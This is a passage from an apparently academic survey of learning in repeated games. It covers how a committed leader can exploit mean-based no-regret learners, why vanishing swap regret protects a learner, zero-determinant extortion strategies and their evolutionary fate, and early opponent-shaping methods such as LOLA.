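The Stackelberg value is the most the leader can earn by committing to a strategy when the learner responds optimally to it. Suppose the leader plays Up with probability *p* in every round and the learner knows this. The learner then earns an average of 1.1*p* − 1 from Left, 1 − 2*p* from Middle and 0 from Right.

| Chance of Up | Learner's best response | Leader's average payoff |
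|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Middle | −2 |
| 50% to 91% | Right | 2 − 4*p*, which is 0 or less |
| Above 91% | Left | 0 |

However the leader mixes Up and Down, it averages no more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

In practice, the learner doesn't know *p* and has to rely on the record. Regret measures how well it does this. Let *a*ₜ be the action the learner chose in round *t*, and let *u*ₜ(*b*) be what action *b* would have earned in that round. Over *T* rounds, the learner's regret per round is

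(1/*T*) × [max over *b* of Σ *u*ₜ(*b*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*a*ₜ)].

This is the gap between what the best single action would have earned and what the learner did earn. To find swap regret, sort the rounds by the action the learner used, find the action that would have earned the most within each group, and add up the gains:

(1/*T*) × Σ over *a* of [max over *b* of Σ (*u*ₜ(*b*) − *u*ₜ(*a*))], where the inner sum covers only the rounds with *a*ₜ = *a*.

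Either kind of regret is called vanishing if it shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the leader does. A learner with vanishing swap regret also has vanishing regret, but the reverse isn't always true.

### How a leader builds up a misleading record

The simplest learning rule is to play whichever action would have earned the most so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that this rule can earn nothing. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round the one with the better record earns 0 points and the other earns 1. The learner always picks the action that earns 0, although sticking with either action would have earned about half a point per round. Any rule without randomness has this weakness, because an opponent that can predict the next action can make sure it earns nothing.

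The standard remedy is exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge. The learner chooses at random, but each point an action would have earned multiplies its probability relative to the others by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, an action three points ahead of another is eight times as likely to be chosen. With *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a suitable factor keeps regret over *T* rounds below 2√(ln *k*/*T*) per round. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.03.

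Exponential weights is a mean-based rule, which means the learner hardly ever plays an action whose average payoff so far is clearly worse than the best action's. Mean-based learners are naive because they treat an opponent's past moves as a fair sample of its future ones.

In the game above, the leader can exploit this by playing Up for the first half of the series and Down for the second. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. The table shows each action's hypothetical total at several stages of the series.

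| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Switches to Right |
| 800 | −250 | −200 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

For the first 500 rounds, the learner plays Left and earns 0.1 each time, while the leader earns nothing. When the leader switches to Down, the learner keeps playing Left for about 50 more rounds, losing 1 each time, because Left still has the highest total. It then plays Right for the last 450 rounds, which earns the leader 2 each time. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but it would have lost 500 points in the first half, so its total only catches up with Right's as the game ends.

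The leader finishes with about 900 points, or 0.9 per round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. The learner finishes with about 0 and has no regret, since no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole series. But its swap regret is 450, or 0.45 per round, because Middle would have earned 450 points in the rounds when the learner played Right.

Real mean-based learners shift gradually from one action to the next, but Deng and colleagues proved that the same plan works against all of them. As the payoff of 0.1 shrinks towards zero, the leader's average payoff approaches 1 per round.

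The leader can predict when the learner will switch only if it knows what the learner is trying to achieve. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* notes that earlier research on steering assumes this knowledge. Even with it, the best plan can be hard to find. Deng and colleagues describe the problem as steering a point through a space with one dimension for each of the learner's actions, and they leave open how to compute the best route.

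Vanishing regret is enough to protect the learner in two kinds of game. The first is a constant-sum game, where the learner loses whatever the leader gains, so a guarantee for the learner also limits the leader. The second is a game in which the learner has only two actions. The only possible swaps are then to replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both at once. Ordinary regret limits the gain from each single swap, and the gain from making both is their sum.

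### Why vanishing swap regret protects a learner

Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's swap regret vanishes, the leader earns at most *VT* over *T* rounds, plus a term that grows more slowly than *T*, where *V* is the Stackelberg value. The leader therefore can't average more than *V* per round in the long run, even if it adapts its play to everything the learner does.

Across all the rounds in which the learner played Right, the leader played Up some share of the time and Down the rest. If the learner's swap regret is close to zero, Right must have been close to a best response to that mix, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by swapping Right for another action. The leader therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to that mix and letting the learner respond with Right, which is at most *V* by definition. The same holds for the rounds with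 Left and the rounds with Middle, and so for the whole series. The leader's plan in the 1,000-round game worked only because the learner kept playing Right against a leader that always played Down, and Right is not a best response to Down.

A learner can achieve vanishing swap regret by running one copy of an ordinary learning rule for each of its actions, a method that Hartline credits to Blum and Mansour. Each copy is responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays that copy's action, and recommends what to play instead. The learner sets its probabilities so that it consults each copy as often as it plays that copy's action. For example, suppose there are two actions, and that the first copy recommends action 1 with probability 0.9 and the second recommends it with probability 0.3. The learner plays action 1 with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Each copy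 has low regret over its own rounds, so the learner would have gained little by swapping any action for another.

The leader's plan would not work on such a learner. The copy responsible for Right has almost no record when the learner first switches to Right, so it soon learns that Middle earns 1 in these rounds and recommends Middle. The leader then loses 2 per round.

### A learner that resists steering can still do badly

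The theorem limits what the leader can gain, but it doesn't guarantee the learner a good payoff. Deng and colleagues also showed that, under mild assumptions, a leader can earn very nearly the Stackelberg value against any learner with vanishing regret by playing its best fixed strategy until the learner responds to it. In some games, this leaves the learner with very little. Suppose two firms are dividing a contract, and each can yield or insist on the larger share.

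| Payoffs (leader, learner) | Yield | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Insist | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the leader always insists, the learner gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so it learns to yield. The leader then earns 5, its Stackelberg value. The learner earns 1, its minimax value, which is the most it can earn against an opponent that tries to keep its payoff as low as possible. A learner with vanishing regret always gets at least its minimax value in the long run, but it is not guaranteed more.

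A stubborn learner that always insists would do better against many leaders. A leader maximising its own payoff would yield to get 1 rather than 0, and the learner would earn 5. But a leader that cared more about hurting the learner than about its own payoff would insist too, and the learner would earn nothing, so each rule does better against some leaders.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compared learning rules by how much they earn the learner against a leader who knows the rule and responds as profitably as it can. They assumed that the learner doesn't know the leader's payoffs. One rule dominates another if, in the long run, it earns the learner at least as much whatever the leader's payoffs are, and more for some leader payoffs. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

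Every rule with vanishing swap regret is Pareto-optimal. Exponential weights and several other popular rules from the same family are not, because another rule dominates them in large classes of games. The test doesn't identify a single best rule, since infinitely many rules pass it, including the stubborn one.

The proof treats each learning rule as a menu of long-run outcomes from which the leader chooses. All rules with vanishing swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of any other rule with vanishing regret includes all of those outcomes. A mean-based rule's menu may also include outcomes that give the learner only its minimax value. The 1,000-round game ended in one of these, since the learner averaged 0, its minimax value in that game. Removing such an outcome can only help the learner, because a leader that would have chosen it must choose another that is no worse for the learner.

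Other additions may be worth keeping, because a leader may choose them over outcomes that are worse for the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite research on contracts in which both sides do better if the learner uses a rule that the other side can manipulate. They suggest that a learner with a good guess about the leader's payoffs could start with the menu of a low-swap-regret rule and add outcomes that a leader with those payoffs would choose and that benefit both sides.

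Both measures of regret also ignore how the leader would have reacted to different play. For example, a learner that always defects against a leader playing tit for tat has neither regret nor swap regret, because defecting was the best response to every move the leader actually made, but it would have earned more by cooperating throughout. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of regret that takes such reactions into account.

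### How many rounds the protection takes

Low swap regret usually takes longer to achieve than low regret. With *N* actions, standard rules reduce regret to *ε* per round in about (log *N*)/*ε*² rounds, while older methods for swap regret take about *N* times as long (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023, *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*). The table shows the approximate number of rounds needed to reach *ε* = 0.1 when payoffs are between 0 and 1, ignoring constant factors.

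| Number of actions | Rounds for regret | Rounds for swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 690 | 690,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 1.4 billion |

A learner with a million actions will therefore probably never benefit from the older methods. Dagan and colleagues found a method that takes about (log *N*)^(1/*ε*) rounds, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. The number of rounds grows much more slowly with the number of actions than in the older methods, but much faster as the target becomes stricter.

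The new method helps most when the number of actions is extremely large and the target for swap regret is loose. For example, a game with 100 yes-or-no decisions has about 10³⁰ complete plans, and each plan counts as an action. To reduce swap regret to 0.5 per round, the older methods would need about 3 × 10³² rounds and the new one about 15 billion. But 0.5 is half the range of payoffs. For a target of 0.1, the new method would need more than 10⁶⁴ rounds, far more than the older ones.

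Better algorithms can't remove this cost altogether. Dagan and colleagues proved that the number of rounds must grow either roughly in proportion to the number of actions or exponentially as the target becomes stricter. This holds even if the opponent fixes all its moves before the game starts.

Learning can be much faster when no opponent is trying to exploit the learner. If every player uses the algorithm in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026), each player's total swap regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*. Average swap regret then falls almost as fast as 1/*T*, whereas the usual guarantee against a hostile opponent falls only as fast as 1/√*T*.

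A leader may still gain a lot against a learner with low swap regret. Hartline gives a game in which the leader earns nothing unless it plays Up and the learner plays Left.

| Payoffs (leader, learner) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because Right is the learner's best response if the leader ever plays Up. But the learner loses only 0.01 each time it plays Left against Up. A learner with swap regret of 0.005 per round could play Left in every round against a leader that plays Up half the time, and the leader would average 0.5 per round. In this game, the leader can earn up to 100 times the learner's swap regret.

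To keep the leader's average down to 0.1, the learner must reduce its swap regret to 0.001. If it has to allow for payoffs as large as 1, Hartline's bound for two actions guarantees this only after about 5.5 million rounds. But if it knows that its payoffs never exceed 0.01, it can scale them up and get the same guarantee in about 550 rounds. Slow convergence is therefore a problem mainly when the learner loses little from being exploited compared with the other payoffs it has to allow for.

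### Private information and sequences of moves

In a Bayesian game, unlike the games discussed so far, players have private information. In an auction, for example, only the bidder knows what an item is worth to it. According to Hartline, Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller can extract the full surplus from a bidder that uses a mean-based rule, leaving the bidder with no gain from the items it wins.

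Even the definition of swap regret is unclear in such games. Suppose an item may be worth a little or a lot to the bidder, and over many rounds the bidder bids high half the time in each case. It may have split its time evenly between always bidding high and always bidding low, or between bidding high only for valuable items and bidding high only for low-value ones. The average behaviour is the same, but the gain from swapping one plan for another can differ.

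Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, solved this with a new measure, profile swap regret. The calculation splits the two players' average joint behaviour into parts, each pairing one strategy for the learner with one for the leader. It then adds up what the learner would have gained by playing a best response in every part. Profile swap regret is the smallest total that any such split gives.

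They proved that a learner is safe from manipulation in these games if and only if its profile swap regret vanishes. They also found efficient algorithms that achieve this, even though calculating the profile swap regret of a given series of rounds is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known for that calculation. But these algorithms must observe the leader's actions. A learner that sees only what each of its own actions would have earned must meet a stricter condition to be safe.

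*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) describes an algorithm that also keeps profile swap regret low. For linear swap regret, a related measure, it needs fewer rounds than the previous method by a factor of *d*⁵, where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a strategy.

Games with several moves in sequence, such as poker or bargaining, cause similar problems. A learner that tries to minimise swap regret over complete plans may need exponentially many rounds. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) cites a proof that, in some games with *d* decision points, no learner can reduce swap regret to *ε* within about exp(min(*d*^(1/14), *ε*^(−1/6))) rounds. The result is important in theory, but the exponent grows so slowly that the bound rules out very little in games of realistic size. With 1,000 decision points, the formula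 gives only about five rounds, ignoring constants. According to *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), the number of rounds for a fixed target need grow only polynomially with the number of decision points, although the degree of the polynomial increases as the target becomes stricter.

### Manipulating two protected learners at once

Several learners often face the same opponent. For example, sellers in an online marketplace may each use a pricing algorithm while the marketplace's owner watches all of them and sets the rules. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) proved in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that such an opponent can manipulate learners jointly even if each has vanishing swap regret.

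In their example, two learners and a leader each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the leader, and the leader earns 1 if the two learners differ from each other. Both learners use the method with one copy of exponential weights for each action. They see the same record, so they have the same probability *p* of choosing 1, but they draw their actions independently. The chance that they differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50 per cent when *p* is 0.5 and 42 per cent when *p* is 0.7. The leader therefore gains by keeping *p* close to 0.5.

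If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, neither action is ever more than one ahead, so the learners stay very close to 50 per cent and differ in almost exactly half of all rounds. Tossing a fair coin in each round works slightly less well. After 10,000 tosses, one action is typically ahead by about 100, and the learners start to favour it. By a rough calculation, that lead would make them choose it about 62 per cent of the time, so they would differ in only 47 per cent of rounds. A biased coin makes them favour one action even more.

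The proof guarantees the leader an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round over any fixed strategy. The true figure is probably larger, and a similar rough calculation gives about 0.015 over a fair coin. The learners lose almost nothing in this game, because each matches the leader about half the time, so the game isn't an example of manipulation that harms them.

Deng and colleagues' theorem also uses a different benchmark, the Stackelberg value, whereas Collina and colleagues compare the leader's payoff with what a fixed strategy would earn against the same two learners. If the leader tosses a fair coin, any action is a best response for either learner, so they could always choose different actions and give the leader 1 per round. Alternating earns the leader much less. Still, the example shows that learners who are protected individually can give an opponent a reason to change its play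 over time.

Collina and colleagues also designed algorithms that protect the learners jointly. The learners must all follow the same procedure and know one another's payoffs, but they don't need to know the leader's. In each round, they compute a Nash equilibrium of a specially constructed game, which is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. If one learner departs from the procedure in a way that matters to the others, they can detect it and switch to protecting themselves individually.

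To protect themselves jointly, two learners may have to compute a Nash equilibrium, which can take an impractically long time in large games. Collina and colleagues constructed a leader whose payoff equals the most that either learner could gain by changing its own strategy, so the learners can keep it from profiting only by staying close to an equilibrium. Any fast method of joint protection that worked in every game would also quickly find approximate Nash equilibria, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. A single learner doesn't have this problem, because the method with one copy per action never requires it to find an equilibrium.

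## Does extortion survive when its targets adapt or refuse to yield?

A player can also steer a learner by how it responds to the learner's moves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an extortioner rewards its target's cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile, and keeps most of the gain.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described zero-determinant strategies, named after a step in the proof where a determinant becomes zero. Each one fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. A player using one has to remember only the previous round, and a longer memory doesn't help the opponent escape that relation.

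### The extortion equation

With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), mutual defection earns each player 1. Call anything a player averages above that its surplus. An extortioner makes its own surplus a fixed multiple *m* of the target's:

*X* − 1 = *m*(*Y* − 1),

where *X* is the extortioner's average payoff and *Y* is the target's. The table shows one strategy that achieves this with a multiple of 3.

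| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × target's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the target cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that this works. They count the extortioner's chance of cooperating in a round as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. In every row, that chance then changes by exactly 1/26 of the middle figure for the next round. After mutual cooperation, for example, it falls from 1 to 22/26. Over a long series the rises and falls must cancel out, so the middle column must also average zero, and the extortioner's surplus is therefore three times the target's.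 The target's moves affect how often each row occurs, but they can't change this ratio.

The target can only choose how large both surpluses are.

| How often the target cooperates | Target's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Full cooperation is therefore the target's best response, even though the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the comparison, because the target earns more than it would by ignoring the extortioner and defecting, but less than the payoff of 3 it would get with a fair partner.

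A learner that seeks only its own payoff can be led step by step into cooperating with an extortioner. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a multiple of 5 playing a target that adopted small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its score. In all ten runs they show, the target ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) attributes this kind of cooperation to the opponent's learning, not its rationality. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that some programs discovered extortion themselves after reinforcement learning had trained them to shape their opponents.

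A learner with vanishing regret would not yield to extortion. It would come to defect, as it can against tit for tat, and both players would earn the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Extortion works on learners that judge a whole strategy by its long-run results, and judging strategies this way is the better method in most repeated games.

A target also has a reason to refuse if it thinks the extortioner might change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing hurts both players, but it may bring a better offer. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, refusing achieves nothing.

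### Extortioners among their own kind

Extortioners do badly against each other. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so two extortioners eventually get stuck defecting and average 1 each. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) concluded that extortion can't be evolutionarily stable at any finite multiple, because some other strategy always earns more than 1 against extortioners.

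Win-stay, lose-shift is one such strategy. A player using it repeats the previous move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. Against the extortioner above, it loses the match, averaging 1.45 to the extortioner's 2.36. But two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two extortioners earn 1 each. Win-stay, lose-shift players therefore do better than extortioners whether most of the population plays win-stay, lose-shift (3 against 2.36) or extorts (1.45 against 1).

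Unconditional cooperators are easier victims. Extortioners with a multiple of 3 can coexist with them when extortioners make up four-ninths of the population, where both types have an average payoff of about 2.5. But a player that always defects would average 3.2 in that population, so the mixture would not last.

Mutation is another problem for extortion. Adami and Hintze filled a simulated population with a related zero-determinant strategy, which holds every opponent's payoff at 2. The population soon evolved a generous cooperative strategy, although the original strategy could narrowly beat it without mutation. Zero-determinant strategies need exact probabilities, which most of their mutants lack.

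Adami and Hintze found an exception for players that recognise one another, by a tag or their behaviour, and cooperate among themselves while exploiting everyone else. In their example, such players drive out unconditional defectors once they exceed 20 per cent of the population. But if the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the threshold rises to 69 per cent. Outsiders could also imitate the tag. Adami and Hintze therefore expect the advantage to be brief and to start an arms race over recognition.

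Strategies can evolve to recognize their own kind without anyone designing them to. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes strategies trained to spread through a population. Some evolved a "handshake", a sequence of moves that identifies them to each other, and the strategies that best resisted invasion used one. A handshake can therefore protect an established population from extortioners as well as help extortioners cooperate with each other.

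### One population or two

Extortioners survive in very small populations, where beating a rival matters more than scoring well. With the payoffs that Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund used, their advantage disappeared above about ten players.

In larger populations, extortion can still help others to start cooperating. If everyone defects, a lone win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every other round, gets exploited, and averages only 0.5. An extortioner earns 1 against defectors and other extortioners, the same as a defector does, so extortioners can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift players then average 1.45 against the extortioners and 3 against each other, and take over. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped populations escape from defection in this way. Tit for tat had the same effect.

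Extortion is more likely to survive when the two players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. Sellers that extort never meet one another, so they avoid the losses that defeat extortion within one population. However, once the buyers cooperate fully, a seller could earn 5 by always defecting instead of 3.73 by extorting. If sellers make that switch, buyers stop cooperating, so extortion lasts only if the extorting side is slow to change.

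Hilbe and colleagues tested this with simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Biologists call this the Red King effect, the reverse of the usual advantage that short generations give a parasite. The faster side finds its best response before the slower side has changed, so the slower side acts as a leader that has committed to a strategy. By the same logic, a marketplace that revises its rules once a year might be able to extort sellers' agents that relearn every day.

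Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortion also emerged readily when some players had more strategic power than others, both in a model and in an experiment with people. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) found that whether fairness survives between two populations depends on how much future rounds matter and which unfair strategies appear.

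### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

If slowness or stubbornness lets one side extort, it might also let the other side resist. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies that make an extortioner earn less as it uses a larger multiple. They call these strategies unbending.

One strategy that resists extortion is PSO Gambler, described in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies to score well against more than 170 different opponents, and resistance to extortion emerged although they did not train for it. PSO Gambler always cooperates after mutual cooperation. It cooperates 52 per cent of the time after being exploited and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection. After exploiting the other player, it defects again.

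The table compares PSO Gambler with a target that yields completely, using formulas from *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024).

| Multiple | Extortioner against a yielder | Yielder | Extortioner against PSO Gambler | PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
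| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 1.84 | 1.08 |

The extortioner still finishes ahead of PSO Gambler in every match. But it would maximise its own payoff by reducing its multiple to 1, which turns it into a tit-for-tat player. The incentive to reduce the multiple is strong near a fair split and weak far from it. Reducing it from 10 to 3 gains only 0.07 per round, so a greedy extortioner that learns from noisy results might not detect the improvement.

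Whether a strategy is unbending also depends on the payoffs. PSO Gambler is unbending under the standard payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only if two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than two who always defect, and in that case it also outscores the extortioner.

Unbending strategies can also steer learners that aren't extortioners, but not always to cooperation. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, studied a game in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises the other's by *b*. If *b*/*c* is at least the golden ratio (about 1.62), a learner facing an unbending strategy of PSO Gambler's class earns the most by always returning cooperation. However, a learner that improves by small steps may never learn to do this. In one of their examples, with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, a learner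 that never forgives defection and returns cooperation less than one time in seven drifts towards always defecting. Generous zero-determinant strategies, which accept the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, steer the learner to cooperation from any starting point.

People often refuse to yield too. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with extortionate or generous opponents. Participants didn't know that these opponents were computer programs (*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*). The extortioners outscored every participant they played, but earned less than the generous opponents because participants held back their cooperation. Cooperating in every round would have earned participants the most against either type, so a concern for fairness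 explains their behaviour better than payoff-seeking does.

Chen and Fu cite experiments in which some participants stopped resisting extortion when they knew they were playing a program, or when extortioners received a bonus for being competitive. Both conditions make an extortioner less likely to back down.

### Who pays for holding out

Against an extortioner with a multiple of 3, a PSO Gambler player averages 1.30 points per round, 0.61 less than it would get by yielding. The extortioner gets 1.82 less per round than it would if the player yielded. If the extortioner then switches to fair play, the player earns 3 per round, 1.09 more than by yielding. Refusing to yield for 100 rounds therefore loses the player about 61 points, which it recovers after about 56 rounds of fair play. It never recovers them if the extortioner doesn't change or leaves to find another target. If the extortioner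 leaves, any fairness it has learned benefits its next partner.

Holdouts can protect a whole population in the same way. Suppose players meet at random, and everyone is either a holdout using PSO Gambler or a yielder that always cooperates. They all earn 3 from one another. A rare extortioner earns 1.91 from each holdout and 3.73 from each yielder, so it does better than average only if holdouts make up less than about 40 per cent of the population. Above that level, the holdouts protect the yielders, even though the yielders never resist.

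But nothing keeps the share of holdouts above 40 per cent. Like tit-for-tat players among unconditional cooperators, they can dwindle by chance while nobody is extorting. If they become too rare, extortioners spread. Each meeting with an extortioner then leaves a holdout 0.61 worse off than a yielder, so selection favours yielders when more holdouts are needed to stop extortion.

Holdouts have done better than this in simulations, partly because the simulations seldom put holdouts, extortioners and yielders together. In *Outlearning extortioners*, unbending strategies were more common than average in a population of 100, and extortioners almost vanished when selection was strong. Chen, Geng and colleagues placed 100 players on a square lattice, where each played its four neighbours. Mutations were rare, so usually only one or two strategies were present at a time. Holdouts therefore competed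 mostly with extortioners and seldom with yielders that benefited from their resistance.

On the lattice, a single extortioner with a multiple of 3 has a 0.89 per cent chance of taking over a population of yielders and a 0.71 per cent chance of taking over a population of holdouts. The table shows the resulting long-run shares.

| Multiple | Strategies available | Extortioners | Yielders | PSO Gambler |
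|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two | 43% | 57% | – |
| 3 | Three | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| Unlimited | Two | 50% | 50% | – |
| Unlimited | Three | 28% | 33% | 39% |

Much of the drop in extortioners comes from adding a third strategy. If that strategy had been a second type of yielder, the same formulas would give extortioners 27 per cent at a multiple of 3 and 33 per cent at the limit. PSO Gambler's resistance therefore lowers the extortioners' share by only about 3 to 6 percentage points. The effect is small partly because Chen and colleagues assumed very weak selection.

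### Slow learners as accidental holdouts

A population can also contain stubborn members just because some of them learn slowly. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 learners whose moves depended only on the other player's previous move. Each had a level of reciprocity, its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and a level of forgiveness, its chance of cooperating after the other player defected. At every step, every learner adjusted both levels in the direction that most improved its payoff against the whole population.

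Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 0.5 and raised the other's by 1. In return, each extra act of cooperation gained the player an average payoff equal to the opponent's reciprocity minus its forgiveness. Cooperating more therefore increased a player's net payoff only when that difference was above 0.5.

When everyone learned at the same rate, the whole population ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied widely around the same average, the population moved instead to generous tit for tat, with payoffs close to the maximum. Players using this strategy always return cooperation and forgive about half of all defections.

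Both populations first went through a stage in which nobody forgave. By then, fast learners had lost much of their reciprocity. Slow learners that had started with high reciprocity still had most of it, because they had changed little while the pressure was against both reciprocity and forgiveness. By the time they stopped forgiving, their reciprocity was under almost no pressure. When Wolfe and Plotkin swapped the learning rates at this stage, a population that had learned at varied rates still reached cooperation after switching to a low uniform rate. A population that had learned at a uniform rate still ended in defection after switching to varied rates.

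According to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's formulas, many of the reciprocators at this stage were nearly extortioners. In this game, a player that never forgives and returns cooperation 71 per cent of the time enforces a multiple of 3. Such players made it worthwhile for others to cooperate and then became more generous themselves, so extortion was again a step towards cooperation rather than the final outcome.

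Generous tit for tat did not withstand every disturbance. Wolfe and Plotkin shifted the strategies of randomly chosen learners in 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with uniform rates. The populations always returned to full reciprocity when rates varied and never did when rates were uniform.

The slow learners probably lost out during both this recovery and the original move to cooperation, because they kept cooperating while faster learners exploited them, though everyone benefited later. Learning rates in the model never change, and successful learners don't multiply, so it is unclear whether selection would preserve slow learners or remove them before their reciprocity became useful. Small random errors in learning also led a uniform population to cooperate, so cooperation doesn't require varied learning rates. Wolfe and Plotkin left out strategies that take a player's own last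 move into account, including PSO Gambler and most forms of extortion. Adding them might change what happens once forgiveness has collapsed.

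## How do artificial agents learn to steer one another's learning?

An extortioner keeps one strategy and waits for its target to learn to yield. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions both for their immediate payoff and for their effect on how another agent learns, and it can keep changing its strategy as the other learns. The leader in the 1,000-round game did this too, but people had worked out its plan in advance. Since 2017, researchers have built agents that learn on their own how to shape others.

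### Looking one step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of steering another agent's learning with a method called LOLA, which applies to agents that learn by gradient ascent. Such an agent represents its strategy with adjustable numbers (parameters) and makes the small change to them that would most increase its payoff.

Suppose two agents have one parameter each, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, and earn *V*₁ and *V*₂. A naive learner changes *θ*₁ by *δ* × ∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₁, where *δ* is its step size, as if *θ*₂ were going to stay the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase what it will earn after the other agent's next learning step:

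*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η* × ∂*V*₂/∂*θ*₂

and *η* is the other agent's step size. Because Δ*θ*₂ depends on *θ*₁, the agent can differentiate its payoff through the other's learning. For small steps, it changes *θ*₁ by approximately

*δ* × [∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₁ + *η* × (∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂*θ*₁∂*θ*₂)].

The added term multiplies how much agent 1 gains when *θ*₂ increases by how much a change in *θ*₁ alters the other's next step.

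For example, suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Agent 2 cooperates with probability *q*. If it does, agent 1 cooperates with probability *r*; otherwise, agent 1 defects. Agent 1 then earns 2*q* − *rq* on average, and agent 2 earns 2*rq* − *q*. If *q* and *r* are both 0.5, raising *r* lowers agent 1's payoff at a rate of 0.5, so a naive agent 1 reduces *r*. But a higher *r* would also give agent 2 a reason to cooperate more, which would benefit agent 1. LOLA's extra term accounts for this effect and equals *η* × 1.5 × 2, or 3*η*, so a LOLA agent raises *r* if *η* is above one-sixth.

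LOLA agents learned to reciprocate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their play matched tit for tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for naive learners, which usually ended up defecting.

The method requires access to the other agent's parameters, which a real competitor would hide. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a version that estimates them from the other agent's moves. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins of two colours. Each agent is assigned a colour and loses points when the other takes a coin of that colour. Agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for agents that had to estimate them. Both versions also assume that the other agent is a naive learner and look only one learning step ahead.

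### Treating the other's learning as the environment

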